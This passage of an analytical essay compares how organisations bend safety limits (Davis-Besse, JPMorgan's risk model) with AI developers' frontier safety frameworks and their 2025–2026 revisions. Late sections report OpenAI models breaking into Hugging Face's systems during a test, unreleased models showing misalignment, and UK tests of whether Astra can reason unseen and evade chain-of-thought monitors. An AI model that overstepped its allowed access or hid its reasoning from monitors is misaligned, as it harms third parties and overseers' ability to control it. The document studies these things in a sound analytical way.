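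NRC (2004) protested that GAO's draft was unbalanced. In the agency's defence, its staff had been weighing the risk from cracked tubes and did not know about the cavity. The corrosion had been developing for years, so the delay did not cause it, and an inspection at the end of December would have found nearly as much. But postponing the inspection meant that the reactor ran for another 47 days with a badly weakened lid.

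The staff's lack of knowledge was also a reason to inspect sooner. NRC inspectors had seen signs of leaks and corrosion at the plant but did not recognise their importance or fully report them. An estimate based only on the known fault leaves out whatever else an inspection might find, so it makes delay look safer than it is.

Waiting was easier for both sides at the time. FirstEnergy could inspect during refuelling and avoid a separate shutdown, and the NRC did not have to enforce an order the company opposed.

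### A new measure at JPMorgan

JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office invested deposits that the bank had not lent out. In the first three months of 2012, its London traders increased a portfolio of credit derivatives from $51 billion to $157 billion. The value of these contracts depends on how likely companies are to default. The traders had a limit on value at risk, an estimate of the daily loss that a portfolio will exceed on only a small share of days. A 95% value at risk of $100 million means that the bank expects to lose more than that on one trading day in twenty.

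A US Senate inquiry reported in March 2013 that the office had breached its risk limits and advisory levels more than 330 times in the first four months of 2012, or nearly three times a day. In January the office's trades pushed the whole bank over its value-at-risk limit of $125 million for four days. Jamie Dimon, the chief executive, and the bank's chief risk officer approved a temporary limit of $140 million, which was due to expire on 31 January. The request for the higher limit referred to an improved model that was coming.

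The bank adopted the new model on 30 January. It halved the office's measured risk for the same positions, from $132 million to $66 million. This ended the breach without the traders selling anything and gave them room to take on more risk.

When a new measure halves every reading, keeping the old limit has the same effect as doubling it. Suppose the chemical plant fitted a gauge that showed half the true pressure. If the threshold stayed at a reading of 8 bar, the crew would not act until the true pressure reached 16 bar, and the tank would already have burst at 12.

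The new figure was wrong partly because of simple mistakes. The bank's own review found that staff ran the model through spreadsheets, copying data between them by hand. One formula divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average, which probably halved the measured volatility. The bank went back to the old model in May. The portfolio eventually lost at least $6.2 billion.

A separate risk measure had given a much better warning. Around the beginning of March it indicated that the portfolio could lose $6.3 billion in a year, but a risk manager in the investment office dismissed the results as "garbage". When an organisation has several measures, people can usually find a reason to distrust the most alarming one.

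The override formally required independent approval, because a separate group at the bank had to review the new model. That group approved it after limited testing, under pressure for a quick decision from the investment office, which had developed the model. Obeying the limit would have meant selling at a loss, and the office's positions were so large that its own sales would have pushed prices against it. The bank's supervisor received reports of both the breach and the new model but did not question them at the time.

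A bank should replace a model that overstates risk, and staff believed the old one did. But the bank could have run both models side by side and enforced the limit using the old one until reviewers had explained why their results differed. Whoever set the original limit could then have set a new one for the new model. Credit Suisse made a similar change for Archegos when it adopted a milder crash scenario.

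### When a waiver is the right answer

A limit can be wrong in general or only in a particular case. At the McGuire reactor, a required shutdown might have needed the same pumps that had failed. Limits may also need to change as knowledge improves, which is a reason AI developers such as Anthropic give for revising their safety policies. Aldrich's decision about the booster parachutes was reasonable because he knew NASA risked losing only equipment, and he was responsible for the whole programme.

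If a rule allows no exceptions, people may bypass it before it prevents any harm. Suppose a tank's pressure switch stops production twenty times a year, nineteen of them because the gauge reads high in hot weather. If the crew has no approved way to keep running, someone will eventually disconnect the switch, and it will not stop production when the pressure is dangerous. A four-hour waiver, allowed only when a second gauge shows a safe pressure, would avoid most of the needless stoppages and keep the protection.

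Legislatures do much the same. In 1985 the US Congress set yearly targets for reducing the federal deficit, backed by automatic spending cuts. Two years later it moved the date for balancing the budget from 1991 to 1993. In 1990, when the law called for cuts of more than $80 billion, Congress replaced the system with one that limited spending directly. The original law allowed exceptions for war and recession, but it provided no moderate response if the deficit far exceeded the target at any other time.

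The US law on closing failing banks makes action harder to put off, because any delay needs a second agency's agreement and soon expires. Mulloy needed nobody else's agreement for his waivers. The NRC, rather than the company, made the decision on Davis-Besse, but the agency documented it poorly.

An expiry date does not help much if renewal is easy. Each of Mulloy's waivers covered a single flight, and he granted another for the next. JPMorgan's temporary limit also had an end date, but the new model removed the breach a day before the limit expired. Renewal could become harder each time, with a second waiver for the same problem requiring new evidence and approval from someone more senior. By the third request, that person would have good reason to refuse and to insist that the organisation either fix the problem or openly change the limit.

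## What AI developers' safety frameworks require at a threshold

AI developers write their own safety limits, test their own models against them and can change the limits by publishing a new version. Anthropic published nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them from February 2026 onwards. It keeps a public changelog, so anyone can follow how the required action at each threshold has changed, whereas outsiders learned of NASA's waivers and JPMorgan's new risk model only after the losses.

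### If-then commitments

In an if-then commitment, a developer promises to have specified safeguards in place if a model has a specified dangerous ability, and to delay the model if they are not ready. For example, a developer might promise that if a model can guide someone with an undergraduate science degree through making a dangerous pathogen, it will not release the model until filters reliably block such requests and the model is hard to steal. If the filters take four months longer to build than the model, the developer must delay the release by four months. Without the promise to delay, the developer would start work on safeguards when the model crossed the threshold but could release it before they were ready.

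METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, promoted the idea in 2023 under the name "responsible scaling policy". Anthropic published the first such policy that September, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) followed in December, and Google DeepMind issued its own in May 2024. Later that month, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to set thresholds and, in the extreme case, not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds.

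Holden Karnofsky, then at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, made the general case for such thresholds in two 2024 papers. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* argues that people who disagree about how soon dangerous AI will arrive can still agree on what to do if it does. A sceptic gives up little by promising to stop at a point they think is decades away. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* proposes abilities that could serve as thresholds, and ways to test for them. Karnofsky later joined Anthropic, where he argued for replacing its specific commitments with goals.

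### Anthropic's duty to pause

Anthropic's 2023 policy defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter safeguards at each level. The company committed to pausing the training of more powerful models whenever its safeguards fell behind. It allowed an exception in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and said it would consult governments before using the exception.

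Anthropic was to test its models at every fourfold increase in effective compute, and every three months. A model was meant to pass only if a successor would need about six times as much effective compute to become dangerous. The successor would have at most four times as much by the next test, which left a margin of about 1.5 times. But if a successor needed only three times as much to become dangerous, it could reach that point before the next test.

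Anthropic (2026) describes in its version notes what it found when it reviewed the policy's first year. In one area of risk, staff had not explicitly designed the tests to establish the sixfold buffer that the policy relied on, because their methods could not predict it with confidence. They used observation and rough predictions instead. One round of tests finished three days late. Some tests also left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, so they could have made a model look safer than it was. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk.

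### From fixed tests to judgement

The second version, in October 2024, kept the commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, but changed how Anthropic would decide whether a model needed stronger ones. The reasons in the table come from the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

| Part of the policy | 2023 | October 2024 | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
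| Tests | Specified in advance | A case that the model is far enough from the threshold | Fixed tests may miss new risks or be too cautious |
| Buffer | Sixfold | Informal estimates of how further scaling would affect results | The science could not support a precise figure |
| Longest gap between assessments | Three months | Six months | Frequent deadlines left less time for thorough testing |
| Ability to copy itself and adapt without human help | Stricter safeguards | More testing and faster preparation of safeguards | The ability did not need ASL-3 safeguards at the level first considered |

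Replacing fixed tests with a case for safety made the rule stricter in one respect, because Anthropic now had to show that a model was safe enough. On the night before the Challenger launch, by contrast, engineers had to prove that launching was unsafe. But Anthropic also judged whether its own case was good enough. The change to the last row more clearly loosened the requirements. Reaching that level of autonomy had required stronger safeguards, but after the change it prompted a review instead.

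The duty to halt also had more exceptions in the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* in force from May 2025. If a model needed ASL-3 safeguards before they were ready, Anthropic could reduce the interim risk to "acceptable levels" by other means instead of waiting. A footnote also let Anthropic lower its requirements if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards, provided that Anthropic acknowledged the overall risk and pressed the US government to regulate. Anthropic's duties under the policy could therefore already depend on its competitors before 2026.

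Anthropic made two smaller revisions in 2025. In March it dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below. In May, the same month it first activated ASL-3 safeguards, it excluded sophisticated insiders from the people its ASL-3 security had to stop. It argued that the main danger at that level was a large number of users getting past the filters, and that few employees would be capable of stealing a model. Both arguments are plausible, but a company about to face a requirement is badly placed to judge how strict the requirement should be.

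### What the 2026 policy requires

Anthropic completely rewrote its safety framework in February 2026, separating what it plans to do alone from what it thinks every developer would need to do to keep catastrophic risk low. The version in force from 8 July 2026 has four thresholds.

| Ability or use of the AI | Anthropic's own plan | Recommended for the whole industry |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly helps people with basic technical training to make known types of chemical or biological weapon | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | A strong argument that individuals and small teams are not significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
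| Replaces the rare specialists needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Extend those protections to more uses, and advise governments on detection | The same argument for well-funded groups, probably with security strong enough to resist many state attackers |
| Works in sensitive settings where it could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe more likely | Report on the models' abilities, behaviour and monitoring | A strong argument that the models will not do so |
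| Automates or dramatically speeds up AI research | Research new security methods, log all critical development work and use AI to check the logs, and test models for hidden goals | Strong arguments covering state-backed users, malicious employees and the models themselves |

The middle column mostly lists work that Anthropic will do, and the right-hand column mostly lists results that a developer has to show. Anthropic expects to meet the recommendations for known weapons and sabotage but does not guarantee it, and says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

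The automated-research threshold is now the only one that can require Anthropic to delay a model. Anthropic calls a model that crosses it "highly capable", and whether the company must delay that model depends on its rivals.

| When Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon have one | Delay until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until the lead is gone |
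| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | Delay until its own risk reduction is at least as good as theirs |
| A close competitor has weak safeguards | None |

If a competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay. It remains free to pause in any other situation and would "strongly consider" doing so.

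These conditions are hard to meet. If five competitors are close behind, and Anthropic has a 70% chance of having strong evidence of good safeguards at each one, independent of the others, it has only a 17% chance of having that evidence for all five. A delay required because of Anthropic's lead can continue only as long as that lead lasts, so if the nearest rival is nine months behind, the limit is nine months, even if the safety argument is not ready by then. When Anthropic cannot tell what its rivals are doing, development continues unless its leaders choose otherwise.

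Anthropic must publish a risk report every three to six months, explaining whether the benefits of its models justify their risks. The chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer" approve the report and decide on any development plans that follow from it. If their case for going ahead relies heavily on the risk that other companies' models already pose, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve. This adds a check on the argument most open to abuse, but it is weaker than the rule in US banking law that a second agency must agree to any delay.

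Outside reviewers must examine a report if it covers a highly capable model and leaves out information readers would need to judge the risk. They see the full text and publish their own views, but cannot block a model. At least 200 employees also see the full report, and staff can report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously. Anthropic's chief executive and scaling officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. Anthropic may publish the new text on the day it takes effect.

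### Why Anthropic gave up the general promise

Anthropic (2026) reported, when explaining the rewrite of its safety policy, that the old version had partly worked. It had pushed the company to develop better filters against weapons requests, and other developers had adopted similar frameworks within months. Anthropic had also hoped that crossing a threshold would convince other companies and governments to act, but this mostly did not happen.

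Anthropic found measurement harder than it had expected. By early 2026 its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high either. It supported an extensive laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic had also reported that it was finding it harder to rule out that its models had reached the automated-research threshold, and that doing so took more subjective judgement than it liked.

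This ambiguity is a better explanation of why thresholds did not persuade outsiders than of why Anthropic should drop a promise to pause. The cost-loss rule can justify safeguards even when a test is inconclusive, and Anthropic had activated ASL-3 as a precaution.

The more important part of Anthropic's argument is about collective action. The company could implement ASL-3 safeguards on its own, but expected later ones to be beyond any single developer. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security able to stop priority operations by the most capable states was "currently not possible". Keeping a promise to wait for such security might have forced Anthropic to stop for years while competitors continued. It could have defined the later safety levels to be easy to meet, but thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

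Whether one developer's pause would make the world safer depends on how its competitors respond. Suppose a careful developer adds 1 percentage point a year to the chance of a catastrophe and two careless ones add 2 points each, for a total of about 5. If the careful developer stops and nothing else changes, the total falls to 4. If its customers and staff move to the other two, and each then adds 2.5 points, the total returns to 5. If each adds more than that, the pause has increased the risk. Anthropic thinks a pause could have this result, because the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful one could no longer do research on the most advanced models. Nobody has measured how large this effect would be. A pause might also help by persuading governments or competitors to act.

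### The critics' case

Critics object to the broken promise as well as to the new policy. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz credits Anthropic with announcing in advance that it would not keep its earlier commitments. But he argues that people had relied on them, and that abandoning them makes it harder for AI companies and governments to trust one another later. He thinks Anthropic should face consequences for breaking the original promise, even if making it was a mistake.

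Some evidence of this reliance comes from *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that many of the company's recruits joined because it was known for some responsible practice. The essay does not single out the promise to pause, but it was among the best known of those practices. These recruits may trust the next promise less, much as the builders on Kydland and Prescott's flood plain did not believe the government's promise.

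Anthropic's reply has to be that circumstances changed, which is partly true because governments moved more slowly than it had hoped. But competition already existed in 2023, and the company knew then that it probably couldn't provide some of the later safeguards alone. An outsider could reasonably have expected the first policy to make clear that the duty to pause depended on government help.

The other objection is that Anthropic judges whether it has met its own conditions. The new policy requires a "strong argument" that a model is safe, and the company decides what counts as strong. Mowshowitz therefore reads the policy as a plan that rests on trust, and sees little in it that would bind the company. In a dispute covered in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Nathan Calvin, a policy advocate, criticized the loss of unilateral commitments to slow or stop, among other things. Amodei answered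 by citing decisions that had been costly for Anthropic, such as delaying a model and refusing to sell to companies based in China. These decisions are evidence that Anthropic's leaders will accept losses for safety, but a threshold is meant to require action even when they don't want to take it.

Some of Anthropic's duties remain unilateral. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* cites its commitment to keep at least ASL-3 protections at the weapons thresholds, whatever competitors do. Anthropic must also maintain a public list of safety goals and grade itself on them. One goal was to be able, by January 2027, to find ways around its own biological and chemical weapons filters at least as well as the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that it met this goal in October 2026, nearly three months early. Publishing goals can therefore lead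 to safety work, but meeting one does not show that the company would stop if it missed another.

### The threshold for automated research

The threshold for AI that speeds up AI research has changed more often than any other. Anthropic worries that such a system could leave less time to build every other safeguard.

| Version | What would cross the threshold |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | AI that can significantly advance AI development |
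| March 2025 | Two separate levels: fully automating entry-level research work, and dramatically accelerating the growth of effective compute |
| February 2026 | AI that compresses two years of progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one |
| April 2026 | A doubling in the rate at which AI's overall abilities improve, and not merely in researchers' productivity |
| July 2026 | A doubling compared with both the fastest sustained rate seen without much help from AI and the rate expected without it, where the trend seems likely to accelerate further |

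A model also crosses the current threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost.

Anthropic illustrates the doubling with a year in which computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple, so effective compute grows ninefold. Doubling the rate means fitting two such years into one, which makes the growth 81-fold (9 × 9). The distinction between progress and productivity matters because progress depends on more than researchers' effort. If researchers produced twice as many ideas but had no more computers to test them on, progress would less than double. The April wording, which Anthropic described as a clarification, therefore ruled out a reading under which the company would have crossed the threshold sooner.

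The July revision settled a different case, in which AI only offsets a slowdown. Suppose that progress ran at 1 unit a year before AI began to help, that a chip shortage would now have cut it to 0.5, and that AI tools bring it back to 1. AI has doubled the rate compared with what it would otherwise have been, but progress is no faster than before. Anthropic decided that this should not count, because the earlier trend may just be continuing. That fits its aim of catching the start of runaway improvement. But in this example AI is already responsible for half of all progress, and people may find it hard to follow what the AI is doing even if the overall pace looks normal. The separate sabotage threshold covers part of that risk.

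Anthropic admits that the threshold has been difficult to define, and a definition may well need several attempts. The public changelog gives reasons for the July change. But each revision came as the company's models were getting closer to the threshold, when it had the most to lose from a strict definition.

On 10 November 2026 Anthropic told US securities regulators that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. As Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, the policy allows this because it counts a doubling that the company will "observe or expect". An expected doubling gives earlier warning than an observed one, since benchmark scores rise only after the research behind them is finished. But a forecast is harder for outsiders to check, and Anthropic did not disclose which models it had in mind or how much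 acceleration it expected.

The day before, Anthropic had judged, with some uncertainty, that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. The company can therefore cross the threshold before any particular model counts as "highly capable", and its duties to delay and to seek outside review depend on that term. The duty to delay also covers a model that Anthropic will "imminently" develop, so when the duty applies depends largely on how the company interprets that word.

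UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* reports that Anthropic was considering another revision to preserve human control over the development of its most advanced models. Later that month, Anthropic announced that it would delay its next model and wait 14 days before using new models to improve their successors, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving*. Amodei called the company's recent steps voluntary and hoped to formalise them over time.

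### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) comes closer to a tripwire, because one of its levels calls for a halt whether or not OpenAI is ahead of its competitors. The framework covers biological and chemical abilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In each area, a model at the High level could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and one at the Critical level could open new routes. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

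| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Example: self-improvement | As useful as giving every OpenAI researcher a skilled mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | A superhuman AI research scientist, or major model improvements in a fifth of the time they took in 2024, for several months |
| Required before release | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | Safeguards at a higher standard |
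| Required during development | Security controls | Safeguards throughout, and a halt until OpenAI has specified what they should be |

OpenAI sets its Critical level for self-improvement at five times the earlier pace of AI progress, compared with twice for Anthropic's threshold. The baselines and measures differ, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but rapid acceleration could require new action at Anthropic well before it required a halt at OpenAI.

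OpenAI starts with automated tests that it can run on many models, then does deeper studies where needed. A Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI staff reviews the results, judges whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough, and recommends what to do. The chief executive, or someone they appoint, decides and may accept any remaining risk. A board committee oversees the process, and the board can reverse the decision. Proposed changes to the framework go through the same approval process.

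Under the simpler rule in the 2023 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI gave each model a risk score after taking its safeguards into account. It could release only models that scored medium or lower, and could continue developing only those that scored high or lower. Under the 2025 version, OpenAI applies the thresholds to a model's abilities and assesses separately whether the safeguards are sufficient. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, finds this clearer and welcomes the attention to misaligned models inside the company. But it concludes that the framework "isn’t much of a commitment" because the document does not specify how confident OpenAI must be in its safeguards.

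*Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presented OpenAI's changes as stronger requirements. AI News' *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* reported particular attention to a provision that lets OpenAI lower its safeguards if another developer releases a model with High or Critical abilities without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the reduction publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

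These conditions limit how far OpenAI can lower its safeguards. If two developers each had to remain stricter than the other, neither could use the clause to undercut the other. A third developer with no such rule could still lead both to lower their safeguards towards its own level. OpenAI also judges for itself whether its change adds much risk, and this is the marginal comparison that can lead to risk creep. Still, the clause keeps existing safeguards in force until OpenAI has evidence for lowering them, whereas Anthropic's duty to delay begins only when it has evidence that the duty applies.

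The halt at the Critical level also has a weakness, because OpenAI can end it by specifying the missing safeguards. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August 2026 that the company was revising the framework after its Astra model came close to the Critical level in cybersecurity. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* placed the model at that level. Some revision was unavoidable, since the 2025 text had left the Critical safeguards for later. But this meant that OpenAI would settle them when a finished standard was most valuable to it commercially, much as the plant's directors would if they decided what a stoppage involved only after the pressure had passed 8 bar.

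OpenAI has published a separate document on how it meets new legal requirements. OpenAI (2026) said in May that the Preparedness Framework remained the basis for managing its most serious risks and included practices that went beyond the law. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described protections for containing models during research, testing and monitoring them before and during internal use, and preventing misuse after release. A rule that applies only at release would miss a model that causes harm during research or internal use.

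### Google DeepMind's alert thresholds

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* defines "critical capability levels" at which a model, without extra protection, could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. These levels cover areas such as weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. The company runs early-warning tests with an alert threshold below the critical level, set low enough that a model should not reach that level before the next round of tests.

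The alert threshold is set below the critical level, so an alert does not mean that the model is dangerous. It triggers a required review, in which staff assess how close the model is to the critical level, with outside experts if necessary, and draw up a response plan for the company's internal safety councils to approve. For a model that has reached a critical level, the company prepares a safety case, a structured argument that its protections are adequate, and makes the model generally available only if the responsible internal body accepts the safety case. The September 2025 version of the framework extended these reviews to some large-scale uses inside the company.

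Under the first version of Google DeepMind's framework, in May 2024, if a model reached an alert before protections were ready, the company would either put further development or deployment on hold or take other steps, such as more precise tests, to make sure that the model did not reach a critical level unprotected. A hold was not the default. In February 2025 the company added that some protections are much less valuable to society unless all developers adopt them, and that its own adoption might depend on whether others did the same.

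By 2025, all three companies had made some of their duties depend on what competitors did. If each company believes that at least one of the others is careless, none has to slow down, even if all of them would prefer that everyone did. The same clauses can support a higher standard if the companies can show one another that they have strong safeguards. A company's ability to prove its safeguards to a competitor may therefore matter as much as the wording of its own threshold.

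### A grade for the frameworks

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the frameworks that 12 companies published after the Seoul summit against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The criteria cover how companies identify, analyse and reduce risks, and how they assign responsibility for them.

The 12 companies scored between 8% and 35%. A company that matched the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%, so even the highest scorer lost marks by falling short of what other companies already did. The remaining 48% of marks required practices that none of the 12 had fully adopted.

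Rules for halting development were among the weakest parts of the frameworks. Almost none of the companies clearly stated which level of ability would make them pause, and most set no numerical limit on the risk they would accept. These gaps are related, because a company that has not decided how much risk to accept has no obvious point at which to stop.

The scores measure what companies wrote down, not what they did. A developer might stop in a crisis even if its framework is vague, or change a precise framework instead of following it. The study also came out before Anthropic rewrote its framework in 2026 and before OpenAI began to revise its own. Its criteria favour definite thresholds and numbers, but Anthropic found that it could not measure some of the things it had promised to act on. A sixfold buffer offers no more protection than an informal estimate if nobody can tell whether a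 model is inside it.

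## AI capability thresholds that were reached, 2025 to 2026

Since May 2025, developers have had to apply their frameworks to models that had reached a threshold or might have, and they usually could not tell which. Their responses have ranged from adding filters to holding back their largest training run.

### Precautions in 2025

Anthropic acted first, releasing Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 with ASL-3 safeguards, which it had not used before. It could no longer rule out, as it had for earlier models, that the model could significantly help people with basic technical training make biological or chemical weapons. It had not established that the model could do this, but its policy let it apply the stricter safeguards first and finish the assessment later. Anthropic added filters that check requests and answers for weapons-related content as the model runs. It also tightened security around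 the model's weights, the learned numbers a thief would need to copy the model, for example by limiting how fast data can leave its systems.

According to *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026), OpenAI's models were approaching the High level in biology by June 2025, so the company set out plans for stronger safeguards, more testing, work with outside experts and extra security controls. In July it released ChatGPT agent, which can carry out tasks on a computer, and treated it as High without firm proof that it had reached that level.

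Google DeepMind reported that two of its models reached alert thresholds in 2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the threshold for cyberattacks, and the company sped up its work on protections. In August, a version of Gemini 2.5 called Deep Think reached the threshold for weapons, and Google released it with additional safeguards.

None of the three companies announced a pause in training. They added protections to products they were about to sell, and most customers would never notice a filter on questions about pathogens. These cases are good evidence that developers will act on an uncertain result when acting barely affects their business, but almost no evidence about whether they would pause training if a tripwire required it.

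OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) still described the High rating in biology as precautionary, pending laboratory studies that might change it. Astra, the company's newest model, had exceeded the warning level on three of four tests, but two of those three may have become too easy to be informative. On one of them, a test of practical laboratory knowledge, whether Astra exceeded the 80% warning level depended on how OpenAI counted refusals. It scored 63% if refusals counted as wrong answers and 90% if they counted as right ones. OpenAI used the higher figure, which is the cautious choice.

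### Astra and the Critical level

OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026. That month, a watchdog group alleged that the company had broken its own safety commitments when it released its latest coding model. OpenAI denied this (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). Six months later, the company had to deal with the Critical level, at which its framework calls for a halt.

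The dates below come from OpenAI's posts, including *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), and from a list of incidents in KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, during a test |
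| 7 August | OpenAI announces that it cannot rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra, and pauses Astra work that does not meet new security controls |
| 18 August | OpenAI reports a two-week pause in some training, keeps its largest planned run on hold and promises to revise its framework |
| 28 August | OpenAI restarts the large run |
| 1 September | OpenAI designates Astra as Critical, its first model at that level |
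| 3 September | OpenAI releases the model as GPT-6 Astra |

A model counts as Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. It also counts if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal, source code and standard tools, but no ideas for the attack. After 29 hours it had broken out of a widely used web browser and could run commands on the computer, but the experts then found that this copy lacked some of the usual protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. In a separate test, it started from an ordinary user account and took full control of a well-protected operating system within 12 hours.

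Irregular, a security firm that tested Astra for OpenAI, had more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. But it solved none of the seven hardest, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The definition refers to "many" hardened systems, and OpenAI's expert tests covered only a browser and an operating system, so the company could probably have defended a High rating for a while longer. It chose the more cautious reading, although a Critical rating also advertises the model's capabilities.

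### Effects of the breach and of the threshold

OpenAI has not always given the same reason for slowing down. On 18 August it presented the Hugging Face breach and the Astra finding together and told reporters that its new measures were not simply a reaction to the breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. In its 1 September post, however, OpenAI linked the two-week pause to the breach and said it had used the time to secure its training systems. The pause affected reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error to earn rewards, and covered some of Astra's training.

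The timing also suggests that the breach prompted the slowdown. Immediately after the breach, OpenAI stopped research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access, then decided case by case which could resume. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that staff told a security conference in the first week of August that the company was slowing its testing while it upgraded security. OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra only on the evening of 6 August. A source quoted in Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) also attributed a broader change in thinking at AI companies to the breach.

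The Astra finding led to narrower measures. OpenAI paused Astra work that did not meet the new controls and began to monitor all use of the model with tools, having previously monitored only some kinds of work. It also encrypted saved copies of the model and required new versions to pass alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as intended, before staff could use them widely.

Both causes probably contributed to the hold on the largest run. The breach had shown that the training systems were not secure enough, and the run was meant to produce future versions of Astra, whose abilities made an escape more dangerous. But the broadest stoppages began after an accident. The threshold mainly set the conditions for OpenAI to keep working on one model.

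The models that broke into Hugging Face were not rated Critical, so the threshold for a halt either was too high to prevent the first serious incident or measured only part of what mattered. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying that the company had always promised to act if its models' abilities got ahead of its work on safety and alignment. He also said that unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment". Altman was therefore worried about what models were inclined to do, as well as the capabilities that the framework's thresholds measure.

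### What OpenAI had to do and what it chose to do

The framework that OpenAI published in April 2025 required some of these steps, but not others.

| What OpenAI did | What its framework called for |
|---|---|
| Added controls on the development of Astra from 7 August | Extra safeguards during development once a model has reached Critical or is forecast to reach it |
| Paused only the Astra work that did not meet those controls | A halt to further development at Critical until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
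| Paused some training for two weeks after the breach | A review if safeguards do not work as expected, but no pause |
| Announced the Astra finding while the model was still in development | Public disclosure for major releases |
| Limited the most advanced cyber tools to a small group of testers | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, by whatever means OpenAI selects |
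| Began to revise the framework in August | An update before any model reached Critical, which OpenAI expected but did not promise |

OpenAI continued some of its work on Astra, with smaller training runs and with evaluations that met the new requirements. This may have been consistent with the framework, because the halt applies to models that have reached the Critical level, and on 7 August OpenAI had only failed to rule that level out. OpenAI could also argue that its new controls were the missing safeguards, in which case the halt ended almost as soon as it began. An outsider cannot tell which interpretation OpenAI used.

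The order of events also made the tripwire easier to satisfy. On 1 September OpenAI announced in a single post that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were good enough for release. The company therefore never publicly had a Critical model without adequate safeguards, and the rule for that situation never visibly applied. The timing may be innocent, since OpenAI spent August gathering evidence about the model while strengthening its protections. But a developer that decides when to designate a model Critical can generally wait until it is ready to meet the requirements.

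OpenAI had said that its framework needed replacing, but the promised revision was not ready when it released Astra, its first Critical model. It assessed Astra against the April 2025 thresholds. On 22 September it added results for two smaller models to the system card, using the same High and Critical levels. No revised framework seems to have appeared since.

### Outside checks on Astra

Several outside groups tested Astra before its release, but the release did not require their approval. The framework makes such testing optional. Four private firms tried to get past the safeguards and were given more information than ordinary users about what was being blocked. They found no method that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious weakness. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, found that a protected version of Astra refused 83% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should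 refuse, compared with 66% for Sol.

The UK's AI Security Institute studied whether Astra could evade monitoring, but had limited time and could not complete its tests of longer tasks that involve tools. It estimated that Astra could solve competition mathematics problems of about 31 minutes' difficulty half the time without writing any reasoning, compared with under four minutes for Sol. This is worrying because OpenAI's monitors partly rely on a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers or acts.

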